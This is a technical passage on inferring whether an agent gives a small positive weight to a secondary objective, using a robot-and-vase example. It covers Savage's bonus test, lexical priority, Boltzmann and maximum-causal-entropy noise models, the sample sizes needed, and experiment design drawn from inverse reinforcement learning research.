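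A model may also express indifference by giving the same answer regardless of the order of the options. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. *Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets the constant "A" as indifference, and finds that treating such cases as 50–50 gives better predictions of models' other choices. However, a model with a habit of answering "A" would give the same answers if it had a preference too weak to overcome that habit. Suppose a model that always prefers more money answered "A" in both orders when the car was compared with $3,000, and again with $3,100. It could not be exactly indifferent in both comparisons, so in at least one it would have a preference that its answers do not show.

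Long before language models existed, Davidson and Marschak warned that analysts who interpret every inconsistent choice as indifference will probably find indifference everywhere. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes the passage.

### Savage's bonus test

Leonard Savage suggested a sharper test in 1954, in which the experimenter adds a small amount of money to the option the agent did not choose. Any bonus, however small, should change the agent's choice if it was indifferent, but a small enough bonus should not if it had a strict preference.

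For the robot, adding a bonus of ε to the short route's primary return makes that route score 10 + ε, while the long route scores 10 + w. A robot with zero weight takes the short route at any positive ε, whatever it did at the tie. A robot with a positive weight takes the long route until ε exceeds w. More generally, it switches when the bonus exceeds w times the secondary gain, so the bonus at which it switches measures the weight.

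| Robot | No bonus | Bonus of 0.1 on short route | Bonus of 0.5 on short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weight, flips a coin | Either | Short | Short |
| Zero weight, habit of taking the long route | Long | Short | Short |
| Weight of 0.3 | Long | Long | Short |
| Lexical priority | Long | Short | Short |

The bonus test separates the robot with a weight of 0.3 from the robot with a habit, which even a thousand ties could not do. But it doesn't separate the robot with lexical priority from the robot with a habit. Moving the vase does, unless the habit is to spare the vase whenever the primary returns are equal. In that case the two robots behave identically in every environment, and only their inner workings could differ.

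No real bonus is infinitely small. A robot with a weight of 0.05 would also switch at a bonus of 0.1, so the test shows only that the weight is no larger than the smallest bonus tried. Danan mentions this as a possible reason experimenters seldom use the test and usually let people randomize or delegate the choice instead. He still thinks a small bonus would be a useful check on whether an apparent preference is strict.

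Danan's formal version distinguishes what an agent would choose from what it likes. He assumes that if the agent likes one option strictly more than another, it chooses the one it likes more. If it likes both equally, it may choose either, which he calls "indifferent selection".

He also assumes that the agent can compare any two options. This is true of the robot, whose options all have scores, but it may not be true of people. Someone who cannot decide whether a career in law is better than one in music may still be unable to decide if the lawyer's salary rises slightly. Such a person could refuse a small bonus without having a strict preference. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) treats indifference and this inability to compare as different things that experiments need to tell apart.

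Danan proves that, under two more assumptions, an agent's choices determine what it likes. Nonsatiation means that every option has a strictly better one arbitrarily close to it, such as the same option with a little more money. Continuity means that if options arbitrarily close to a are at least as good as a′, then so is a. When the small improvement is money, the agent likes a at least as much as a′ exactly when it would choose a over a′ whenever a comes with extra money, however little.

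The proof has two steps. If the agent likes a at least as much as a′, then it likes a plus any positive bonus strictly more than a′, so it chooses a plus the bonus. Conversely, if it chooses a plus a bonus over a′ for every positive bonus, it must like each of these improved options at least as much as a′, since otherwise it would have chosen a′. As the bonus shrinks to zero, the improved options approach a, so by continuity the agent likes a at least as much as a′.

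### One pattern of choice, three preferences

To show why the assumptions are necessary, Danan gives an example with two goods. An agent always chooses the bundle with the larger total quantity, and if the totals are equal, it chooses the bundle with more of good 1. Suppose one bundle has 3 units of good 1 and 2 of good 2, and another has 2 of good 1 and 3 of good 2. The agent takes the first bundle, but if the second gains 0.01 units of good 2, it takes the second instead.

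At least three different preferences fit this pattern:

- The agent's preferences match its choices exactly. It cares about the total first and good 1 second, and is never indifferent between different bundles.
- The agent is indifferent between all bundles, and the whole pattern is a habit.
- The agent cares only about the total, and taking more of good 1 is its way of settling ties.

Continuity rules out the first preference. Under that preference, the second bundle is better than the first if it contains any extra good 2, however little, but worse if it contains no extra, so the agent's ranking jumps. Nonsatiation rules out universal indifference, under which no bundle is better than any other. Only the third preference satisfies both assumptions.

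If the total is the primary objective and good 1 the secondary one, the first preference is lexical priority and the third is a weight of zero on the secondary objective. The choices rule out any positive weight, because an agent that maximized the total plus w times good 1 would refuse the improved second bundle whenever the improvement was smaller than w. They rule out lexical priority only if the agent's preferences are assumed to be continuous. An observer who applied Danan's theorem to a robot with lexical priority would therefore conclude that it gave the vase no weight.

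### Should an observer assume continuity?

Continuity is a standard assumption in economics, and dropping it has strange consequences. A robot that gave its primary goal lexical priority over protecting vases would break any number of them for the smallest gain in primary return. Few people treat any two goals this way when a tiny gain in one would mean a huge loss in the other.

Shakerinava and colleagues make the opposite case in their axiomatic work. They consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Suppose a robot prefers a prompt delivery to a late one, and prefers either to injuring someone. If injury is such an outcome, no gamble between a prompt delivery and an injury is exactly as good as a late delivery, which violates continuity.

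They prove that if this is the only kind of exception to continuity, the agent needs just two numbers to compare gambles. It first compares the probabilities of staying safe and then, if these are equal, the expected utility given safety. In one of their examples, the secondary objective, reward, affects the agent's behavior only at ties. The agent gives up a high reward to take a safer path, but goes for the reward where two directions are equally safe.

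Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite lexicographic decision process with discounting, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state, just as with an ordinary reward. An agent's preferences therefore don't have to satisfy continuity for such a policy to exist. When an agent instead maximizes one reward subject to a fixed limit on another, a common way to write safety requirements, the best policy may need to randomize and may depend on where the agent starts.

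They acknowledge that lexical objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off against each other, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice. They also note that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Sugishita and Carvalho's weight provides such a reward for linear programs.

Continuity seems a reasonable default for most human preferences, but a poor one for an artificial agent whose designers may have given safety strict priority. An observer who doesn't know the design can conclude from the bonus test that the secondary objective's weight is below some small number, but not that the agent is indifferent to that objective.

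### Rare ties and informative near-ties

Exact ties are rare when environments or rewards are drawn at random. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that if rewards come from a continuous distribution, two distinct options tie with probability zero. A tie requires the rewards to satisfy an exact equation, and the solutions take up no volume in the space of possible rewards, just as a plane takes up no volume in three-dimensional space. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to whole courses of action. Almost every reward function has just one optimal pattern of visits to states, although a constant reward makes all patterns tie.

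A similar result holds if the reward is fixed and the environment varies. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that for any reward that differs between states, almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible transition probabilities.

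These results have little bearing on environments that people design. Any environment with a transition probability of exactly zero belongs to a set of zero volume. This set includes every maze, board game and other environment without randomness. Designers also tend to use round numbers and regular layouts. A robot that must go three squares east and three squares north on a grid has 20 equally short paths. A test that only records pass or fail gives every passing answer the same score. Ties are common in such settings, and an experimenter can also create them on purpose.

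When exact ties are unavailable, an observer can use near-ties, which can be more informative. Suppose the short route earns 10 and the long route earns 9.99. If the robot takes the long route, it gives up 0.01 of primary return to save the vase, so its weight is at least 0.01, a minimum that an exact tie could not establish. The table shows what an observer can infer from one choice if the robot is perfectly optimal.

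| Return of long route | Robot takes short route | Robot takes long route |
|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | Weight from 0 to 0.01, or lexical priority | Weight of at least 0.01 |
| 10 | Weight of 0 | Any weight, or lexical priority |
| 10.01 | None of these | Any weight, or lexical priority |

Agents that learn from experience can treat near-ties as ties. The lexicographic algorithms of Skalse and colleagues need a tolerance because estimates of two equal returns will rarely match exactly. But the proof that they learn true lexical priority requires a tolerance smaller than the gaps between the values of different actions, and designers generally cannot know those gaps in advance. With a larger tolerance, the agent can lose primary return over many steps, up to a total of the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. If the tolerance is 0.05 and γ is 0.9, the robot may lose up to 0.5.

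At a single near-tie, such a robot may look as if it has a positive weight. With a tolerance of 0.3, it will give up as much as 0.3 of primary return to save one vase, just like a robot with a weight of 0.3. The two behave differently when a second vase is added to the short route, because the robot with the weight will give up as much as 0.6 to save both vases, while the robot with the tolerance will still give up no more than 0.3.

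Near-ties, like continuous choices, can mislead an observer who misjudges the primary objective. If the observer thinks the long route earns 9.99 but it earns 10.01, a robot that takes it may care only about the delivery.

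## Agents that make mistakes: noise, sample size and wrong models

An agent that sometimes takes a worse option can reveal a weight that wouldn't show in an optimal agent's behavior. An optimal robot takes the short route over the long one at every weight below 1. Suppose instead that the robot makes mistakes, and makes them more often when it loses less return by them. By taking the long route, a robot that puts zero weight on the vase loses 1 unit of return, while a robot with a weight of 0.3 loses only 0.7. The second robot therefore takes the long route more often, and an observer can detect the difference by counting enough trips.

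### Boltzmann-rational agents

A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the highest return the agent could still get after taking that action. The noise parameter β sets how often the agent errs. The agent chooses almost at random when β is close to 0 and gets closer to always acting optimally as β grows.

With two options, the log-odds of choosing one over the other (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal β times the difference in Q. For the robot, the log-odds of taking the long route are β(w − 1). If β is 1, the robot takes the long route on 27% of trips with a weight of zero and on 33% with a weight of 0.3. In general, a weight of w adds βwG to the log-odds of an option, where G is the extra secondary return from that option. This is exact as long as w is too small to change the agent's best choices later.

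In their paper on invariance, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the observer knows β, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Unless the secondary objective consists entirely of these two transformations, different weights produce different choice probabilities, so unlimited data would reveal the weight, however small.

This includes weights that a perfectly optimal agent would never show. For instance, if the vase stands on the long route, a Boltzmann-rational robot that cares about it takes that route less often. But if the secondary objective is half the primary one and w is 0.2, the robot behaves as if all its stakes were 10% higher. An observer who doesn't know β cannot tell this robot from one with zero weight and a β that is 10% higher.

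A Boltzmann-rational agent also visits every state it can reach, given enough time. Unlike an optimal robot, it sometimes enters the hallway that forks, so the observer can see how often it chooses the branch without a vase.

*Human irrationality* (2021) proves that Boltzmann-rational behavior can be arbitrarily more informative about an agent's reward than perfectly rational behavior. In all three of the paper's environments, some kinds and amounts of irrationality led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. The gain depends on the observer modeling the mistakes correctly.

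Inferring the weight from mistakes also depends on worse mistakes being rarer than minor ones. Suppose the robot takes its best route 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two routes at random. It then takes the long route on 5% of trips at every weight below 1, so its mistakes don't show which of those weights it has. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the behavior of such "epsilon-greedy" agents identifies the best action but not how much better it is.

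### Maximum-causal-entropy agents

A maximum-causal-entropy agent randomizes on purpose because at each step it receives, on top of its ordinary reward, a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice. This entropy is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Under the optimal policy, the log-odds between two actions are also proportional to their difference in value, with 1/λ in place of β, but these values include the entropy bonus the agent expects to receive later.

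Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the feasible set for such an agent in closed form. A reward function f fits the policy exactly when

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

for some function v that gives each state a number, where E is the average over next states. Any v will do. Setting it to zero gives a reward of λ log π(a|s), under which the agent is simply rewarded for doing what it usually does. The terms in v are potential shaping, with Φ = −v.

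Some ambiguity must remain because there are more unknown rewards than independent probabilities in the policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but the policy has only 30 independent probabilities because the four in each state add up to 1. Econometricians often supply the other 10 values by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state, such as doing nothing. An observer who already knows R1, R2 and λ has only w to find, and 30 probabilities are more than enough unless every policy has the same secondary return.

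Kang proves that an agent whose tastes fluctuate at random, in a way only the agent can see, has exactly the same choice probabilities as one that randomizes deliberately, if the fluctuations follow a suitable Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve). No record of states and actions can therefore distinguish the two explanations. This hardly matters for inferring a weight, because the weight shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both.

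It does matter whether the agent counts its future randomness as a benefit. Suppose the long route splits, one step in, into two equally good branches. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the chance to randomize there adds 0.9 × log 2, or about 0.62, to the long route's value for a maximum-causal-entropy robot. With zero weight on the vase, this robot therefore takes the long route on 41% of trips, while a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 1 takes it on 27%. An observer who assumed the first robot was Boltzmann-rational would infer a weight of 0.62 on the vase. With four branches, the zero-weight robot would take the long route more than half the time, even though that route has a lower ordinary return.

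### How many choices it takes

Observers need a lot of data to detect a small weight, and real observers have limited data. Suppose an observer knows the probability p that the agent would take an option if it gave the goal zero weight, and wants to detect a shift of d in the log-odds of that choice.

After n independent choices, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)). A two-sided test at the 5% level reports an effect when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from the baseline. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true shift must be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in total. Setting d equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

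n ≈ 7.84 / (p(1 − p)d²).

The table applies this formula. The primary gap is the advantage of the better option, measured in log-odds.

| Primary gap | d = 1 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 31 | 3,100 | 314,000 |
| 2 | 75 | 7,500 | 750,000 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 118,000 | 12 million |
| 10 | 173,000 | 17 million | 1.7 billion |

The figures for d = 1 are rough, because the formula assumes a small shift. When the options are tied, a shift of 0.01 moves the agent's choices from 50% to 50.25%. With a gap of 10, the agent takes the worse option about once in 22,000 choices, and the observer needs to see about 78,000 of those rare choices to notice that they are 1% more common than they would be without the shift.

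Halving the weight quadruples the number of choices needed. Since the weight cannot be negative, an observer could justify using a one-sided test, which replaces 7.84 with about 6.2. But an observer who has to estimate the baseline from an equally large control group needs four times as many choices in total.

There is a best amount of noise. Take the robot's two original routes and a weight of 0.01:

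| β | Trips by long route at zero weight | Shift in log-odds | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.001 | 31 million |
| 1 | 27% | 0.01 | 399,000 |
| 2.4 | 8.3% | 0.024 | 178,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.1 | 17 million |

A very noisy robot barely responds to the weight, and a very precise one almost never takes the long route. The number of choices needed is lowest when β is about 2.4.

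*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) supports this arithmetic. It covers maximum-causal-entropy agents whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as R1 + wR2, and proves that the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of complete runs observed. The paper measures this error with the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the fit worsens as each weight moves away from its best value. For the robot's single choice, the Hessian is p(1 − p)/λ, and the leading term in the error formula gives a squared error in w of about λ²/(np(1 − p)). The square root of this is the standard error above, converted from log-odds to weight.

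They also prove that when the model is correct and the environment has no randomness, no estimation method can do better than 1/n, apart from constant factors. Detecting a weight of 0.01 would therefore still take a lot of data with a better algorithm, but it could take little data in an environment where the agent's choices respond more strongly to the weight, because the Hessian is larger there.

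The guarantees of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour hold even if the agent does not fit the model, but then the estimate converges to the weight that fits best, which may not be the agent's own. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove similar guarantees for a method that first estimates the agent's choice probabilities and then uses a least-squares rule to pick one reward from the feasible set. They state that the rule selects a representative reward without removing the ambiguity. More data makes the estimate of that reward more precise but does not make it more likely to be the agent's actual reward.

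Sampling error disappears if the observer can read the agent's choice probabilities directly, as researchers can with some language models. The observer still has to know what those probabilities would be if the agent gave the goal no weight.

### Near-optimal agents and weak training pressure

Many agents make mistakes that don't fit a simple formula. Their training may have stopped early, or they may be unable to plan far enough ahead. The observer may know only that the agent's return is within some amount e of the best possible.

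A policy that is within e of optimal for R1 is also nearly optimal for R1 + wR2 when w is small. No policy's combined return can exceed J1* + w·max J2, and this policy's is at least J1* − e + w·min J2, so the policy is within e + w × (the range of J2) of optimal. If w is 0.01 and there is one vase, a robot trained perfectly on deliveries alone loses at most 0.01 by ignoring the vase.

Tolerance for error widens the set of weights that fit each choice. The table compares a perfect robot with one whose combined return may fall short by up to 0.1:

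| Options (primary return) | Choice | Weights if perfect | Weights if within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (10), long (9) | Short | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.1 |
| Short (10), long (9) | Long | At least 1 | At least 0.9 |
| Short (10), side door (10) | Short | 0 only | 0 to 0.1 |
| Short (10), long (9.95) | Long | At least 0.05 | Any |

If the robot breaks the vase at a tie, an observer can now conclude only that the weight is at most 0.1, not that it is zero. The observer can rule out a weight of zero only if the robot gives up more than 0.1 of primary return to save the vase. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also uses feasible sets to study suboptimal agents.

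The same arithmetic limits what training can achieve. Suppose engineers train the robot on R1 + 0.01R2 in the building with the side door. Breaking the vase lowers the robot's score from 10.01 to 10. If the engineers stop training once the robot is within 0.05 of the best score, it may break the vase on every trip. It would then behave as if it gave the vase zero weight, even though the training reward gave it a positive one.

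Training for longer helps, but slowly. Many training methods change the agent's probabilities in proportion to the difference in return. With these methods, the robot needs about 100 times as many steps to learn a difference of 0.01 as to learn a difference of 1. If returns also vary from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 1, the robot, like the observer, has to detect the difference in noisy data. Detecting a difference of 0.01 at the earlier standard of evidence then takes about 314,000 trial trips, half by each route.

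Engineers often add an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, and this can make a small weight hard to detect even after perfect training. With λ = 0.1 and w = 0.01, the best policy at a tie has log-odds of 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 in favor of the side door, so the robot would save the vase on 52.5% of trips.

### A small weight or a flaw in planning?

All these inferences depend on the observer knowing how the agent errs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine the case where the observer doesn't know this. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. The observer sees only the policy.

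For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Less contrived planners can also make the weight hard to infer. A robot that always takes the short route may plan perfectly and give the vase zero weight, or it may give the vase a weight of 2 but have a planner that fails to notice vases. A small weight is especially easy to hide. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational robot has a bias against long corridors that lowers the log-odds of taking the long route by b, to β(w − 1) − b. If b equals βw, the robot takes the long route exactly as often as an unbiased robot with zero weight.

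Watching the agent in more environments, as Amin and Singh suggest, does not help if any planner is allowed, because some planner will fit whatever the agent does there too.

Armstrong and Mindermann then ask whether a preference for simple explanations would help. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

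- The agent's reward is zero everywhere, and its planner always produces the observed policy.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for each action it in fact takes and 0 for any other, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The signs of those rewards are reversed, and the agent always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each explanation needs little more than a description of the policy, and any correct explanation must contain enough information to produce the policy. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given also adds almost nothing to the length. Describing a robot as loving vases and planning well is thus about as simple as describing it as hating vases and reliably getting the opposite of what it wants.

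They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that any sensible account of a human being is more complex than these absurd ones. The conjecture is less convincing for a robot. If the shortest program that produces the robot's behavior already contains a planner and a reward, then that pair is about as short as any of its rivals. But simplicity still doesn't single out the true explanation, because the sign-reversed version is just as simple.

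People infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what counts as reasonable behavior, and that these cannot come from observation alone. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that even simple ones can single out a reasonable reward. For the robot, it might be enough to assume that the planner treats a unit of combined return the same way whether it comes from a delivery or a vase.

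Rawat and Rust describe a similar approach in economics, for situations where the analyst can take the reward as known and infer the agent's beliefs, as when a tennis server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. An observer can assume the reward to learn about the planner, or assume the planner to learn about the reward, but cannot learn about both without any assumptions.

### Which modeling errors matter

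An observer who makes such assumptions will get some of them slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate work out which errors an observer using the standard models can make and still infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly.

The Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of β, and the maximum-causal-entropy model is robust only to a wrong value of λ. Either error multiplies the whole reward by a positive constant, so the exchange rate between R1 and R2 stays the same.

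This reassurance does not apply to an observer who fixes R1 in advance and estimates only w. Suppose the robot gives the goal zero weight and β = 0.7, so the log-odds of the long route are −0.7. An observer who assumes β = 1 solves w − 1 = −0.7 and reports a weight of 0.3. To avoid this error, the observer can also estimate β by offering the robot two routes that differ only in delivery return. If one route earns 1 unit more than the other, its log-odds equal β.

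A zero-weight robot with β = 5 takes the long route by mistake about once in 150 trips. An observer who assumes perfect optimality must conclude from the first such trip that both routes are optimal, and therefore that w is exactly 1.

Skalse and Abate also consider an observer who wants to know only which policies are optimal. For this observer, the Boltzmann model works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This much weaker requirement helps with small weights only when there is a tie, because otherwise zero and small positive weights have the same optimal policies. In a tie, if the robot uses the side door more often than the short route, the observer can infer a positive weight without knowing the exact form of the noise, but must assume that the robot has no habit that favors the side door.

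Errors about the environment are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer has the transition probabilities or the discount factor even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be very far from the true one. On their scale, where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two rewards, no error in these quantities is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. This is because potential shaping and S′-redistribution leave behavior unchanged only under the discount factor and transition probabilities they were built for.

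Those are worst cases, in which the observer knows nothing about the reward at the start. When R1 and R2 are known, a small error in the observer's model causes only a limited error in the inferred weight, but that error can still be larger than the weight itself. Suppose the long route earns 9 only because it takes one extra step and the true discount factor is 0.9. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.89 expects the long route to earn 8.9. This observer will infer a weight of 0.1 from watching a zero-weight robot with β = 1. To measure a weight of 0.01, the observer would need to know the discount factor to within about 0.001.

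Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the policy itself, such as those from a limited sample. Under any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with the reward, two nearly identical policies can come from opposite rewards. The proof relies on rewards that are almost zero everywhere, which Skalse and Abate expect few agents to have. But a small weight creates this situation when two options tie on the primary objective, because only wR2 then distinguishes them. A robot that saves the vase on 50.25% of trips behaves almost the same as one that prefers to break it and saves it on 49.75%.

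A model can fit the data well and still be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that sometimes takes every action is exactly what a maximum-causal-entropy agent would follow under some reward. So if the reward can take any form, no data from a single environment can contradict the model. The model becomes testable when the reward is restricted to R1 + wR2. With 10 states and 4 actions, it must match 30 independent probabilities using only two unknowns, w and λ, and it will usually fail to do so if the agent is biased.

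### Controlled comparisons

An observer can also cancel the agent's biases instead of modeling them. Suppose the observer records how often the robot takes the long route, both with the vase on the short route and with no vase. A dislike of long corridors lowers the log-odds of taking the long route by the same amount in both conditions, as does a misjudged discount factor. The difference between the two log-odds is therefore βw, whatever the bias.

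The observer can then add 1 unit of delivery return to the long route and measure the second shift in the log-odds, which equals β. Dividing the first shift by the second gives w, so the observer doesn't need to know β in advance. The procedure is Savage's bonus test adapted to an agent that makes mistakes.

Adding a control condition means the observer needs more data. At a tie, detecting a shift of 0.01 in the log-odds takes about 1.25 million choices, half with the vase and half without, compared with 314,000 when the observer knows the baseline. The control is usually worth the extra data. An observer who relies on a known baseline can't distinguish an unnoticed bias of 0.01 from the weight, and collecting more choices would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

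The comparison fails if the bias depends on the vase. A robot that notices only half the vases it passes will respond to them half as strongly on average, so dividing the two shifts will produce about half the weight it actually gives them, or zero if it notices none.

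## Choosing environments that separate a small weight from zero

An observer who can redesign the agent's environment can learn much more than from a single controlled comparison, because each environment has its own threshold weight. If a perfectly optimal agent gives up primary return, its weight is at or above the threshold, and if it gives up none, its weight is at or below it. The observer can therefore measure the weight by building environments with different thresholds.

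In Amin and Singh's maze with two rewarding squares, the walls can set the threshold. Let x be the primary objective and y the secondary one, with rewards of 1 and w for each step the agent spends there, and suppose the agent must settle in one of the two. It prefers y at n steps to x at m steps when wγⁿ is greater than γᵐ, so the threshold is γᵐ⁻ⁿ. With x 11 steps away and y 4 steps away, as before, and γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.48. Each further step to x lowers it by 10%, so a weight of 0.01 changes the agent's choice only when x is at least 44 steps farther away than y. If the walls cut off x, the threshold falls to zero, and an agent with any positive weight heads for y. An agent with zero weight might also end up there, since no other square it can reach gives it more reward.

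### Locating rewards by binary search

Amin and Singh also prove that an experimenter who can set every transition probability can find the reward of each of d states to within ε using on the order of log(d/ε) experiments. Rewards are scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1.

The algorithm first finds the best and worst states. The experimenter sorts the states into pairs and, in each state, lets the agent either stay forever or move to the other state of the pair. The agent's choice shows which state it likes at least as much as the other. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half the candidates for best state. With 100 states, 7 experiments find the best state, and another 7 find the worst.

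The algorithm then estimates the value of each remaining state on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. In each state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it gambles, the state is worth at most 1 − α, and if it stays, the state is worth at least 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α separately for each state, so each experiment halves the range of possible values for every state. Ten experiments narrow the range to about 0.001, and the whole search takes about 24 experiments.

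Detecting a small weight can require halving a gamble's chance of success several times. Suppose the destination is worth 1 to the robot, an empty room 0, and a room with an intact vase w. While the robot is in the vase room, the experimenter offers it a 1/2 chance of the destination, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. A robot with w = 0.01 takes the first six gambles and refuses the seventh, which offers a 1/128 chance. A robot with zero weight takes every gamble, and so does a robot with lexical priority.

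Few experimenters have this much control. For example, someone who can only build walls in a maze cannot make one step carry the agent across it. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for experimenters who must choose from a fixed set of environments. For each environment, the experimenter calculates the smallest volume of candidate rewards that the agent's behavior could eliminate, then picks the environment where this minimum is largest. If the best possible strategy can guarantee eliminating a certain total volume in n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that total in at most n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the volume of all candidates.

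"Volume" here can be any prior probability distribution, and the choice of prior matters a lot for small weights. If the observer thinks all weights from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the greedy rule halves the interval each time. But w = 0 has probability zero under that prior, so separating it from nearby weights does not count toward the volume eliminated. Suppose the observer instead gives w = 0 a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 1. A test with threshold t then eliminates at least (1 − t)/2 of the probability, which is largest when t is as small as possible. An observer who only wants to know whether the weight is zero should therefore start with the lowest threshold available, though halving is a good way to measure the weight.

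### A known task reward as a measuring scale

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) replaces the gambles with a reward that the observer controls. It assumes that a person maximizes θ + R, where θ is a background reward that stays the same in every task, such as a reward for courtesy towards other drivers, and R is a known reward that each task adds, such as a reward for parking in a tight space. For the robot, R is the delivery reward and θ is wR2.

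The observer again runs a binary search, in effect applying Savage's bonus test in every state at once. One reference state has a reward of 0, and every other state offers a choice between staying forever and moving to the reference state for good. The person stays in state s only if θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and leaves only if it is at most 0. The observer then chooses a new R(s) that splits the remaining range for θ(s) in half. If θ(s) is between −1 and 1, ten tasks narrow it to a range of about 0.002. The number of tasks is of order log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states, because R already has known units and the observer does not have to find a best and worst state.

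Often the observer cannot choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore also study a learner that proposes a policy for each task it meets. If the policy falls short of the person's best return by more than a tolerance ε, this counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise, the person gives no demonstration.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every θ still possible, and acts as if the true θ were at its center. Each demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. With d unknown numbers, this multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d + 1))). The first ellipsoid fits in a ball of radius √d. The last one must still contain a ball of radius ε/4, because a mistake larger than ε never rules out a θ within ε/2 of the true one. The ratio of these volumes is (4√d/ε)ᵈ, so the learner makes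 at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, in any sequence of tasks. If only w is unknown, d is 1, and a tolerance of 0.01 allows at most 23 mistakes. With ten unknown numbers, the bound is about 1,570. Amin and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee fewer than order d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case.

The learner may still never discover a small weight. If the person's weight on vases is 0.01 and each task puts one vase at stake, ignoring the vase lowers the person's reward by at most 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.05, a learner that gives vases zero weight never makes a mistake, so nobody corrects it. Amin and colleagues prove that once no further task could produce a mistake, the learner's estimate is within ε of the truth, but an estimate of zero satisfies that guarantee here.

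Between these two cases is an observer who must use one fixed environment but can choose the task reward. What the observer can learn then depends on how much the available policies differ. Amin and colleagues list, for each policy, how often it visits each state, or how much of each known feature it collects. They subtract the average over policies and define the "spread" as the d-th largest singular value of the resulting table, which measures the variation in the direction where the policies differ least. If the spread is positive, some sequence of task rewards gives an error of at most

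ε√((K − 1)/2) / spread,

where K is the number of policies.

Suppose one of the robot's two routes spares a vase, the other breaks it, and the routes are otherwise identical. The spread is 0.71, and the error is at most ε. If the second route breaks the vase only 1% of the time, the spread falls to 0.0071 and the bound on the error rises to 100ε. If both routes always spare the vase, the spread is zero and we can't detect the weight under any task reward.

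### Two environments or two discount factors

An agent that always takes a best action reveals only which option is better. A maximum-causal-entropy agent also reveals by how much, so an observer needs fewer environments. Observing the agent in one environment leaves one number v(s) undetermined for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment can determine these numbers if the agent has the same reward in both. With 10 states and 4 actions, the two environments give 40 equations in 20 unknowns.

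The environments must differ enough. Cao and colleagues call a pair "value-distinguishing" if the equation

g(s) − γ₁E₁[g(s′)] = h(s) − γ₂E₂[h(s′)] for every state s and action a

holds only when at least one of the functions g and h is constant. Each side has the form of potential shaping, so the condition means that only a constant can stay hidden in both environments. The two policies then determine the reward up to a constant.

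*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a condition for this that a computer can check. The condition uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action. Each block consists of I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ give that action's next-state probabilities in the two environments. Two environments are enough exactly when the whole matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. For 10 states, that means 19 of the 20 columns must be independent.

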